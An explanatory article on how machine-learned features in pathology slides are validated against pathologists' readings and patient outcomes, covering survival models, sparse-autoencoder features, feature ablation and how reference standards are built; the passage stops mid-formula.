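# How pathologists validate machine-learned tissue features, and what their agreement shows about patient care

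## What a machine-learned tissue feature is and what validation has to establish

A machine-learned tissue feature is a pattern or score that a computer model measures on an image of a microscope slide. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, have graded some of these features by eye for decades, such as the amount of scarring in a liver or the number of immune cells inside a tumour. Others are patterns that no pathologist had named, which a model picked up because they were associated with early death. Developers usually check both kinds by comparing them with expert pathologists' readings. How much that comparison can establish depends on where the feature came from and its proposed use, which may range from scoring biopsies in a drug trial to deciding who gets chemotherapy.

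### From tissue to a whole-slide image

Tissue from a biopsy or an operation goes into formalin, which stops it decaying, then into paraffin wax, which makes it firm enough to cut. A technician slices off a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lays it on glass and stains it, because unstained tissue is nearly transparent. The routine stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Liver pathologists often add a second slide stained with Masson's trichrome, which highlights the collagen in scar tissue.

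In a tumour, pathologists judge how abnormal the nuclei look, how many cells are dividing, whether the cells still form glands and how far the tumour has grown into neighbouring layers. In a liver biopsy, they look for fat droplets, inflammation, scarring (fibrosis) and swollen, damaged cells called ballooned hepatocytes. They record most of this as a category, such as a tumour grade or a fibrosis stage from 0 to 4, which doesn't show how much judgement went into it. In *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH*, three experts examined small areas of liver slides, and all three found ballooned cells in only 65 of the 118 areas where at least one did.

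A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital copy of the entire section. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) scanned slides at half a thousandth of a millimetre per pixel. At that resolution, a section of 2 by 1.5 centimetres becomes an image of 1.2 billion pixels. The image depends on the laboratory as well as the patient. In *The accuracy–utility gap*, Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues (2026) list fixation time, staining protocol and section thickness among the factors that alter the tissue's appearance before scanning, and scanner optics, colour calibration and file compression among those that alter it during or after scanning. Folds, air bubbles and blur can also change the image. The model's only input is the image, so any of these can affect its score.

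### Features taught from labels and features found from outcomes

Because the images are so large, models usually work on small pieces and then combine the results. AIM-MASH, a tool for scoring liver biopsies, does this with features learned from pathologists' annotations. It scores metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), in which a build-up of fat inflames and scars the liver. The disease was formerly called NASH, and the tool AIM-NASH. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool was built. Fifty-nine pathologists made 103,579 annotations on slides from six drug trials, marking examples of fat, inflammation, ballooned cells, scar and artefacts such as folded tissue. Neural networks learned from these annotations to label the pixels of a new slide. Further networks learned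 to convert the layout of the labelled regions into the grade or stage that a pathologist would give, with whole-slide scores from five pathologists as the target. These networks also estimated each pathologist's habitual scoring bias and left it out of the result. The output is a number on a continuous scale that converts into the usual stages.

Since the model is meant to reproduce a human judgement, agreement with experts is the natural test. If its fibrosis stage matches a consensus of good pathologists about as often as one good pathologist's does, it has learned its task. But it will also reproduce any flaws in the staging system, such as grouping together patients whose livers will fare differently.

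Wulczyn and colleagues wanted their model to learn from the images which features mattered for prognosis, as Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) explains, so they gave it no features to imitate. They used archived slides from patients whose colorectal cancer had reached the lymph nodes (stage III) or had not (stage II), and records of when each patient died of the cancer or was last observed. One network located the tumour. A second converted half-millimetre-wide patches of it into lists of numbers, averaged the lists for each patient and reduced the average to a single risk score.

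The training rule comes from survival statistics and is based on the hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event such as death in one group divided by the rate in another. Under the rule, a patient with score *s* has a death rate proportional to e^*s*, where e is about 2.72, so a patient scoring 2 has a hazard ratio of 2.72 against a patient scoring 1. For each death in the training set, the rule uses that patient's share of the total rate among everyone still under observation. For example, three patients with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have relative rates of 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. The share is 0.67 if the patient scoring 2 dies next and 0.09 if the patient scoring 0 does. Training adjusts the network to make the product of these shares over all the deaths as large as possible.

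That rule is not defined in terms of glands, nuclei or fat cells, so the team had to find out afterwards what the model was responding to. The pattern with the highest risk scores was small clusters of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal bowel lining) close to fat cells. The team named it the tumor adipose feature (TAF).

For TAF, agreement shows only that people can recognize the pattern. Wulczyn and colleagues showed 200 image patches to five people and asked which ones contained it. Two pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and three people who were not pathologists were right on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. An answer counted as right if it matched the computer's own grouping of the images, since no expert opinion on TAF existed. These results suggest that people need no medical training to recognize TAF.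 Only data on patients' outcomes can show whether it matters to them.

A model trained on outcomes may also respond to things of no medical interest. Ten groups of similar-looking patches accounted for more than half of the variation in the colorectal model's scores, and pathologists described one of the ten as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. The low-grade tumour may well explain why those patches scored low, but no overall accuracy figure would have revealed the blur.

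### Measuring a forecast

A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference between groups. Among the cases from 1984 to 2007 that Wulczyn and colleagues held back for testing, patients with cancer in a few lymph nodes died of the disease at 1.89 times the rate of patients with clear nodes. Women died of it at 0.74 times the rate of men. Both hazard ratios are adjusted for the other factors in the analysis.

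Hazard ratios compare groups, and even when the ratio is large, a score can misclassify many individuals. To measure how well a score sorts individuals, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died of the cancer within five years had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The colorectal model reached 0.70 on the held-back older cases and 0.69 on cases from 2008 to 2013, so it put about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Predictions for any one patient are therefore far from certain, but the model can still separate groups quite well. Of the stage II patients in the later cases, 86% of those in the model's lowest-risk band had not died of their cancer after five years, compared with 57% in its highest-risk band.

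All of this concerns prognosis. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, distinguishes prognostic features, which forecast how a patient will fare, from predictive features, which identify who gains more or less from a particular treatment. Suppose that 40 in 100 patients with some feature die without chemotherapy and 30 die with it, while among patients lacking the feature the figures are 20 and 15. The feature is prognostic because patients who have it die more often, whether or not they are treated. But chemotherapy prevents a quarter of the deaths in both groups, so the feature is not predictive on the relative scale that statisticians usually use for this question. Patients with the feature gain more in absolute terms, ten lives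 per hundred against five, only because more of them would have died without treatment. If chemotherapy prevented no deaths among patients lacking the feature, so that 20 in 100 died either way, the feature would be predictive.

Telling these situations apart requires treated and untreated patients, both with and without the feature, preferably assigned to treatment at random. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that their score could help identify the stage II patients most likely to benefit from chemotherapy. Their archived cases can show which patients are at high risk, but that does not establish who would benefit from treatment. They also name differences in past treatment as a confounding factor that is hard to control for.

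### Three claims about one score

Analytical validity is whether a test measures a feature accurately and repeatably. Clinical validity is whether the measured feature relates to a patient's disease or outcome, and clinical utility is whether using the test improves patients' outcomes. A test can do much better on one of these than on another, as the fibrosis score from AIM-MASH shows.

Its analytical record is good, but weaker when slides are scanned at different sites. Iyer and colleagues ran the model ten times on the same images and got identical answers. In a harder test, Pulaski and colleagues rescanned the glass slides on different days, and the fibrosis stages agreed 93% of the time. With scans from three different sites, agreement fell to 87%, and the score missed the team's criterion of 85% because the lower end of the confidence interval was 82%. Iyer and colleagues report a kappa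 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.62 between the model and a consensus of three experts, about the same as individual pathologists achieved.

To assess clinical validity, Iyer and colleagues tested whether the baseline score predicted who would progress among patients from a completed trial who had stage 3 fibrosis, one step short of cirrhosis. The AUC was 0.66 for the continuous score and 0.59 for the same score expressed in whole stages. Among patients who already had cirrhosis, the continuous score predicted liver-related complications with an AUC of 0.61 and a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.71, which barely excludes the 0.5 expected by chance. These figures are modest for a score that agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. However, everyone in each comparison started at the same stage, which removes most of the variation that fibrosis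 staging is meant to capture. The team also split patients into fast and slow progressors, and the two groups separated clearly, but the team chose the cut-offs that maximised the separation in those same patients, and such cut-offs tend to perform worse in new patients.

Even if a later study fully confirmed the forecast, a hospital would still not know whether to use the score. Its doctors might already get the same information from a blood test or a scan of liver stiffness, or they might have nothing to offer patients with high scores except more biopsies. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which thresholds on the continuous scale matter clinically, or whether a fall of less than one fibrosis stage goes with a better outcome. Establishing utility requires comparing patients whose doctors have the score with similar patients whose doctors do not. Battiato and colleagues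 make a more general argument, describing a pathway from tissue to outcome and concluding that evidence from one step cannot replace evidence at the next. Their scheme is conceptual and has not been tested empirically, but it fits the fibrosis score well.

When a feature is learned from patient outcomes, its training already gives a first hint of clinical validity, which must be confirmed in new patients, but there is no expert reading against which to check its analytical validity. Dantone, Lacsamana and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, therefore examined whether their test gave stable results with the same operator, with different operators and in different laboratories. They also used two checks from laboratory chemistry, the limit of blank and the limit of detection.

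### What authors mean by "clinical validation"

Titles and headings are a poor guide to which of these claims a study has tested. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski and colleagues, 2024) measured how repeatable the liver scores were and how close they came to expert readings, but did not track patients' outcomes. In *Generating 2.5D pathology for enhanced viewing and AI diagnosis*, the section headed "Clinical validation" reports how well pathologists agreed with each other and with themselves. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* uses the phrase to mean showing that diagnoses from digital slides match those from a microscope. By contrast, *External validation of precisebreast, a digital prognostic test* (Westenend, Meurs and colleagues, 2025) examined recurrence in 739 patients with breast cancer over a median follow-up of 8.8 years.

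The liver team's approach was legitimate under the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's definition, in which clinical validation establishes that a test acceptably "identifies, measures, or predicts the concept of interest". That concept can be a state of the tissue. If a tool is meant to score trial biopsies as experts would, agreement with experts is the relevant evidence. The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH for that use on such evidence, and left the pathologist responsible for the final reading. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), from the international regulators' group IMDRF, requires a clinically meaningful output for clinical validation. It explains this as a positive impact on health, although it includes diagnosis and risk prediction among the relevant outcomes. The liver study could therefore meet the American definition and still be disputed under the international one.

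"Clinical utility" is used just as loosely. The American definition accepts either a net improvement in health or useful information about diagnosis or treatment. Iyer and colleagues use the term as a heading over results that mostly concern agreement with pathologists about who qualified for a trial and who responded to a drug. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* documents two meanings of that word in machine learning. Some researchers use it for the step in which they tune a model, and others for the final test on cases the model has never seen. The two projects described above differ in this way. Iyer and colleagues divided their development slides into training, validation and test sets, and used the validation set between training and the final test, while Wulczyn and colleagues used their validation sets for the final test. A reader therefore has to check the methods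 to find out what the developers compared the score with and whether the model had already seen those patients.

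## Turning a pattern found by a model into a feature people can score

A survival model gives each patient a number, which doesn't show pathologists what to look for on a slide. Before they can score what the model has found, someone has to work out which tissue patterns raise or lower the number, describe them, and check that other people can find them. Researchers had mostly looked for these patterns in heatmaps or in the patches with the most extreme scores. This suggested explanations but didn't show how much of the model's output they accounted for. The method that measures this began with Wulczyn and colleagues.

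### From risk scores to groups of patches

The team had already developed a survival model on 3,652 colorectal cancer cases. They first checked whether the model's score merely reflected what pathologists already record, by fitting a linear regression that predicted the score from standard clinical features such as age, tumour grade, depth of invasion and lymph node status. The regression explained 18% of the variance in the scores (R²) in both sets of held-out cases, so these features did not account for most of the differences between patients' scores.

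They then looked for the rest in the images. They ran 100,000 tumour patches from the training cases through a second network, which had learned from everyday photographs to tell similar pictures from dissimilar ones. It turned each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for patches that look alike. The k-means algorithm then sorted these lists into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among the lists, assigns each list to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. The team tried between 10 and 500 groups and chose 200, which best fitted the model's scores in the tuning cases.

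Every tumour patch in the held-out cases then went to the nearest of the 200 centres, which gave each patient a list of 200 percentages. The regression was

score = b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₂₀₀p₂₀₀

where p₁ is the percentage of the patient's tumour patches in group 1, and b₁ is how much the score changes with each percentage point. All 200 groups together explained 73% of the variance in the older held-out cases and 80% in the newer ones. Ten groups, picked one at a time for how much each added, explained 57% and 61%. With so many groups, luck is a worry: 200 random numbers per patient would appear to explain about 27% of the variance among the 738 newer cases. The team therefore used an adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors. The group they later named TAF had the largest positive coefficient. Each extra percentage point of it went with a score 0.23 standard deviations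 higher in the older cases and 0.29 higher in the newer ones.

These figures describe the model's scores, and a pattern could explain those scores well without explaining survival. They are also correlations. The survival model never used the groups, and if two patterns tend to occur on the same slides, the regression may attribute one pattern's effect to the other. The evidence is stronger for TAF because Wulczyn and colleagues also ran the survival model on individual patches. TAF patches scored 2.76 on average, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group and 1.03 for patches where pathologists had marked tumour invading vessels, a known sign of poor prognosis. So the model does respond to TAF patches, but the team did not vary the fat and the small clusters of tumour cells separately, so we don't know whether it responds to the fat, the clusters or the combination.

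### Naming the pattern and recognising it

For each of the ten groups, pathologists received the 15 patches nearest the group's centre, all from different patients. They knew nothing else about the group when they graded the tumour, rated the amounts of fat, connective tissue and TILs, and added a description in their own words.

The recognition test covered only TAF. Five readers studied 50 TAF patches, 25 of the most typical and 25 drawn at random from the group, then practised on 50 more patches with feedback based on the computer's grouping. They then judged 200 test patches, 100 of which were TAF. Each reader was right on at least 87% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These are good results after a short lesson, but all five readers co-wrote the paper and probably knew the feature better than an outsider would.

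Scoring a whole case is harder than the recognition test because the reader has to search many slides and TAF is much rarer there. Many of the stage II patients had none. The older held-out cases had about 2,000 patches per patient. Suppose that 40 of a patient's 2,000 patches (2%) are TAF, and that a reader is right 90% of the time on both kinds of patch, which would earn a score of 90% on the recognition test. The reader will find 36 of the 40 TAF patches and wrongly add 196 of the others, for an estimate of 11.6%. For a patient with no TAF, the same reader's estimate would be 10%.

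In practice, pathologists look at the surrounding tissue rather than counting squares, which may help them avoid many of these false alarms. But they also have to decide how much TAF counts as a lot, which the test didn't require. Wulczyn and colleagues write that scoring whole cases consistently would need guidelines, and pathologists took on that task in a later study that compared their scores with survival.

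### What gets lost on the way

The ten groups that pathologists described leave about 40% of the variance in the model's scores unexplained, and all 200 groups leave 20% to 27%. This may matter less than it sounds, because the amount of TAF alone, as measured by the computer, predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.66 in the older cases and 0.68 in the newer ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the full model. Still, the unexplained part could be useful biology or an artefact, and the regression can't show which.

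The groups also depend on visual similarity, as measured by a network trained on photographs. Nothing in that training gives changes in the nuclei more weight than changes in focus, so one of the ten groups was made up of blurred patches. A group can combine two biological processes that look alike, or contain only part of a process that is split among several groups. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that pathologists could refine the groups, and that another network might yield different ones. They don't know what TAF is biologically, but their candidates include fat deposits linked to obesity or bowel inflammation, fat cells that help the tumour, and an irregular invading edge.

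The name "tumor adipose feature" is broader than the group it describes, which consisted of small clusters of fairly abnormal tumour cells mixed with a lot of fat and a little scar-like tissue. A pathologist who had only the name might count any tumour that touches fat. The recognition test doesn't rule this out, because the readers had learned the feature from example images.

The two pathologists' mistakes even suggest that people's concept of TAF differs a little from the group the computer found. Their labels matched the computer's on 87.0% and 90.5% of the 200 patches, but matched each other's on 93.5%, so both pathologists differed from the computer on the same 16 patches. If their errors had been independent, we would expect only two or three such patches.

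### Features from sparse autoencoders

Most recent work starts from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on huge collections of unlabeled slide images and reused for many tasks. Its embedding of a patch typically has 1,000 to 2,000 numbers, each of which mixes several visual properties. Sorting patches into groups doesn't separate these properties, because a patch containing both fat and immune cells can go into only one group.

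A sparse autoencoder allows it to have both features. In the version that Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used in *EXPOSE*, a small network converts the embedding z into a longer list h, then tries to rebuild z from h:

h = max(0, Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises differences between z and its rebuilt version ẑ. The second penalises the total size of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry in h is a candidate feature that ideally responds to one recognisable thing.

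In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. The autoencoder regularly used around 10,000 features, and 30 active features per patch were enough to recover over 80% of the variance in the embeddings.

The features come without names, so someone has to look at the patches that activate each one most strongly. In the evaluation of *Histoscope*, an open-source tool for doing this, two blinded pathologists judged whether each feature's panel of images showed a single concept. They judged that 82% of the panels did, including all 50 features that the tool had labelled as single concepts and 32 of the 38 that it had labelled as mixed. The tool ranks features by how well they pick out one diagnosis, and most of the pathologists' disagreements with it involved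 tissue patterns that occur in several diagnoses. The pathologists judged only whether the images belong together, so a feature can pass this test without playing a part in any prediction.

Kim and colleagues found that typical patches made a feature's meaning clear only in some cases, so they built a second model that generates artificial tissue images from embeddings. They increased one feature at a time and had pathologists look at what changed in the images. The pathologists confirmed that the features corresponded to recognisable tissue patterns.

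In a model that predicts mutations in the gene EGFR from lung cancer slides, the two most influential features both looked like hobnailing, in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. In the generated images, turning up the first feature added tumour and supporting tissue quite generally, so "hobnailing" is too narrow a name for it. Turning up the second mainly changed the cells lining the glands. These images need some caution, because the model that draws them may add things that the feature doesn't contain. Across 530 patients, the two features' correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33, which is far too weak to replace a genetic test, although Kim and colleagues present hobnailing as a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation.

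Researchers can also check a feature against gene activity, which doesn't depend on visual judgement. In the same study, the feature that most influenced a tumour detector had a correlation of 0.49 with the activity of PIGR, a gene involved in transporting antibodies across epithelium, the tissue from which these tumours arise. A model with more features has more chances to match something, so *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) sorts every model's features into the same number of groups before comparing them.

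### Starting from the names

Other teams start with named tissue structures and then look for them in the model. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) did this for prostate cancer in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Pathologists assign prostate cancer to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 according to how the glands are built. The team used an existing dataset of 1,015 small tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined familiar structures, such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. They adjusted a sparse autoencoder so that its features predicted what fraction of the pathologists had marked each spot, which made the pathologists' disagreements part of the training target. Of the autoencoder's 2,048 features, 69 received names. On patches from another hospital, the cribriform features detected cribriform glands with an AUC of 0.85, or 0.79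 when the comparison was limited to pattern 4, where the alternatives look more alike.

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, took 989 terms from the captions of pathology teaching videos. A vision-language model, which represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space, let them express each slide as a mixture of a few terms. Their classifiers are linear, so the score for a class splits into parts:

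score = Σ uₖ(cₖ · w) + ρ + b

Here uₖ is the amount of term k in the slide, cₖ is the list of numbers for that term, w contains the classifier's weights, ρ is the remainder the terms don't capture, and b is a constant. A language model then turned the largest contributions into a short description of the class.

A pathologist approved literature-based reference descriptions of 11 tumour classes and reviewed a sample of the generated descriptions. The main measure, F1, combines the share of generated claims that are correct with the share of reference features that the description includes. It averaged 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. Scoring every term by its similarity to the image, as earlier methods did, reached only 0.11, because many unrelated terms score as similar to any given image. A language model graded the descriptions, but its grades correlated at 0.87 with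 the pathologist's.

The most common error was using a term that doesn't apply to the organ. The vision-language model represented "clear nucleus" and "corp rond" (an abnormal skin cell) with nearly identical numbers, despite their different meanings. Many other terms were too specific. Lazard and colleagues also tried three vision-language models, all of which supported classifiers with AUCs above 0.86. The F1 scores of the models' descriptions were 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22, so a classifier can be accurate even when most of the words used to describe the tumour are wrong.

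The formula guarantees that each term's numbers contribute the stated amount to the score, but not that they measure what the term describes. F1 can't test this either, because it compares the description with what pathologists know about the tumour. If a classifier relied on blur, an accurate description of the classifier would mention blur and get a lower F1 as a result.

### Testing whether the model uses the feature

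Pathologists can't answer this question by looking at images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment*, asked eight pathologists to rank three kinds of heatmap by biological relevance on 25 cases. The team's own heatmaps ranked first in 86% of the senior pathologists' rankings and 97% of the junior pathologists'. But pathologists will naturally prefer a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves, and a map can highlight the right tissue even when the prediction is wrong. This happened in 15% of the errors the pathologists reviewed for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment.

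An experiment on the model is more informative. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which covers general image models, requires that people can understand an explanation, test it by controlled experiment and use it to change the model's behaviour. Switching a feature off and rerunning the model meets the last two requirements. Kim and colleagues did this with a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. When they switched off the five features with the highest estimated influence, the model reclassified as normal more than 80% of the images it had classified as tumour. The strongest feature responded to cords and sheets of large tumour cells, as a pathologist would hope.

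A network may behave oddly just because part of its input is missing. As a control, Zafeiriou and colleagues compared each removal with 20 removals of unnamed features, matched for the number of features and how often they were active. The table shows the change in how often the model assigned each pattern on the same 100 slides.

| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change after removing them | Range over 20 random removals |
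|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The model clearly depends on the named features, but for pattern 4 it also depends on something else, since nearly half of its pattern 4 calls remained. The team notes that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three and that one of its known structures, the glomeruloid gland, had too few examples to get features of its own. A pathologist who checked only the maps of the named features would miss the rest of the model's evidence for pattern 4.

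Getting the expected effect from removing features doesn't prove that they are named correctly. Removing the five features named after comedonecrosis, a form of cell death inside tumour glands, eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls. But only one of the five was tied more closely to comedonecrosis than to any other structure. Most of them are also tied to cords of tumour cells, which often occur in the same places as comedonecrosis, so the model may be responding largely to cords.

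It also matters whether researchers retrain the model after removing features. Witte and colleagues compared pairs of images of the same prostate samples from two scanning set-ups to find features that reveal how the tissue was scanned. They removed these features and then trained a new model to predict relapse within five years. No pathologist rated the features, which the team leaves to future work. On the two familiar set-ups, the AUC was 0.69 both with all 3,840 features and after the removal of 3,500. On four unfamiliar ones, it rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.62. This shows that a new model can do without the removed features, but not whether the original model relied on them. It also suggests that many different sets of features would predict relapse about equally well. If so, the pattern that pathologists name may depend partly on which model they examined.

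## Choosing the pathologists, the reference standard and the cases

Once a feature has a name and a description, pathologists can score it, and researchers can compare those scores with the model's. But pathologists often score the same slide differently, so the result of the comparison depends on who reads the slides, how the researchers combine the readings and which patients the slides come from.

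### How much pathologists differ

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states. Each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. The team compared these 6,900 diagnoses with those of three specialists, who had each read every case independently and then met to settle their disagreements. Each diagnosis fell into one of four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

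The participants matched the specialists in 75.3% of readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia. In the atypia cases, 35% of readings were milder than the specialists' and 17% were more severe. Such differences can affect treatment, since a woman whose atypia is read as DCIS may have surgery or radiation she doesn't need.

The specialists also found these cases hard. Before their meetings, all three had given the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases. Pathologists sometimes change their own diagnoses too. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who reread the same breast biopsies months later repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but in only 53% of cases with atypia. Breast tissue changes gradually from benign to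 malignant, so pathologists can easily place a borderline case in either of two neighboring categories.

The same problem occurs with liver biopsies. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) lists weighted kappas from studies by Kleiner and colleagues (2005), Gawrieh and colleagues (2011) and Davison and colleagues (2020), in which pathologists scored the same biopsies twice. In the 2011 study, the pathologists received training between the two rounds of reading.

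| Feature | Kleiner | Gawrieh, before training | Gawrieh, after training | Davison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.666 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.227 |
| Ballooning | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.487 |
| Fibrosis | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.679 |

Kappa for lobular inflammation (inflammation among the liver cells) ranges from 0.227 to 0.60. If a model's kappa with one of the less consistent readers is 0.3, the low value may be due more to the reader than to the model. The spread also makes it risky to use a kappa from one published study as the benchmark for another, because a developer could choose one that is easy to beat.

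### Building the reference standard

The reference standard is the reading that a study treats as correct. When readers are this inconsistent, the standard will contain errors, and how researchers build it affects which ones.

Using a single expert is the cheapest choice, but that person's habits and mistakes then become part of the reference standard. If the expert labels too many cells as ballooned, a model has to do the same to score well. With only one reading per slide, researchers also can't tell which labels are doubtful.

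Taking the majority of three readers removes some of these errors. If each reader answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6%. But if each reader is right only 48% of the time, the majority is right slightly less often, at 47%. Voting therefore helps only when readers are right more often than not, and it doesn't correct errors they all share.

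In one of the breast cases, the majority was wrong. The case was mostly DCIS with a tiny area of invasion, which two of the three specialists missed when they read it alone. The specialists confirmed the invasion when they met. Under a majority rule, the reference diagnosis would have been DCIS, and a model that found the invasive cancer would have been marked wrong.

Some teams require more than a bare majority to accept a label. Bokhorst, Blank and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of individual tumor buds using keratin immunohistochemistry*, collected seven expert readings on each of 3,000 possible tumour buds. Tumour buds are single cells or clusters of up to four cells that have broken away from a colorectal tumour, and having more of them is associated with a worse prognosis. The experts labelled each candidate as a bud, a larger cluster or neither. All seven agreed on 34% of the candidates.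 The team accepted a label if at least five agreed, which left 41% of the candidates without one. Testing a model only on the labelled candidates will overstate its performance, because the cases that experts find hardest have been removed.

For ordered scores such as fibrosis stages, researchers can use the median. Three readings of 1, 2 and 4 have no majority, but their median is 2. A single extreme reading has little effect on the median. This helps if the reading is a mistake but hurts if that reader alone noticed something important. If two of the three readers habitually score low, the median will usually be low too.

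Discussion lets pathologists point out what others have missed, but it also gives the most senior or most insistent person more influence. A group that meets often may also develop conventions that other pathologists don't follow. The final consensus doesn't show how much the members disagreed at first, so it helps if the team also publishes their separate readings, as Elmore and colleagues did. The specialists' separate readings matched their consensus 90.3% of the time. Comparing this with the participants' 75.3% agreement would be unfair, because only the specialists' opinions had shaped the consensus.

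In another common arrangement, two people read every slide and a third reads only the slides on which they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same answers as a majority vote of three readers but takes fewer readings, provided the third reader doesn't know the first two scores. A third reader who knows them may side with the more respected colleague. Even a blinded tiebreaker never sees the slides on which the first two readers made the same mistake. If each reader is right 80% of the time, that is 4% of slides when their errors are independent, and more if they tend to misread the same slides. The developers of AIM-NASH, the liver-scoring tool, used a tiebreaker in most of their validation studies and a median in some.

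A molecular test or the patient's later history doesn't rely on visual judgement, but it may not measure what the pathologist was asked to judge. A mutation test can be accurate without showing whether a pathologist described the tissue correctly. Laboratories also make errors, and the tested piece of tumour may differ from the piece on the slide. Follow-up takes years, its results depend on treatment, and it may not settle the original diagnosis. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, all 10 biopsies came from women whose later excision was benign and whose next annual mammogram was normal. Those results can't show whether the biopsies contained atypia, since the biopsy may have removed all of it.

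Elmore and colleagues say they have no evidence that a specialist panel predicts outcomes better than ordinary pathologists do.

### Circularity and shared error

A study becomes circular when the people who labelled the training data also decide whether the model's answers are right. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three experts agreed on a diagnosis for each of 240 digital breast slides and marked the regions that supported it. Suppose a team trains a model on some of these slides and tests it on the rest. If the experts draw the line between atypia and DCIS in an unusual place, the model can learn to draw it there too and be marked right, because the same experts diagnosed the test slides. It may then outscore practising pathologists who have never worked with those experts, without being any better at diagnosis.

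The remedy is to have different pathologists judge the test cases, preferably from other institutions. New pathologists may not be enough if they share the same training and conventions. AIM-NASH learned from scores by ten pathologists in the developer's network, and one of its later tests used agreement among pathologists from that network as the benchmark. All of the tool's validation data came from the United States, and the European Medicines Agency recommended that any future validation include pathologists from other regions.

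Independent readers can still make the same mistake as the model if both follow the same misleading cue. This could happen with tumour buds. Bokhorst and colleagues made the buds easier to find by using a brown stain for keratin, a protein in the tumour cells. But inflammation can break up a tumour gland and leave fragments that also contain keratin and look like buds. A pathologist can rule out a fragment by checking for a nucleus, but a heavy stain may hide the nucleus. If experts count these fragments as buds, a model trained to find small brown objects will agree with them by making the same mistake.

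Shared errors can make a model look better. Suppose a model and an expert are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree on all 100 if they are wrong on the same 10, but on only 80 if none of their errors overlap. The model is equally accurate either way, so higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy. Adding more experts won't help if they all follow the same cue. The researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on that cue, such as a second stain that shows the nuclei clearly.

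### Choosing and preparing the readers

The number of readers a study needs depends on whom they represent. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, distinguish between studying particular readers, who are the only ones who will do the job, and studying readers as a sample of a wider group. A hospital with two liver pathologists can test those two, but a company that wants to claim its model is as good as pathologists in general needs a sample of pathologists.

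The formula that Elmore and colleagues used for their confidence intervals shows why. The variance of the average agreement rate is

[V + p(1 − p)/c] / r

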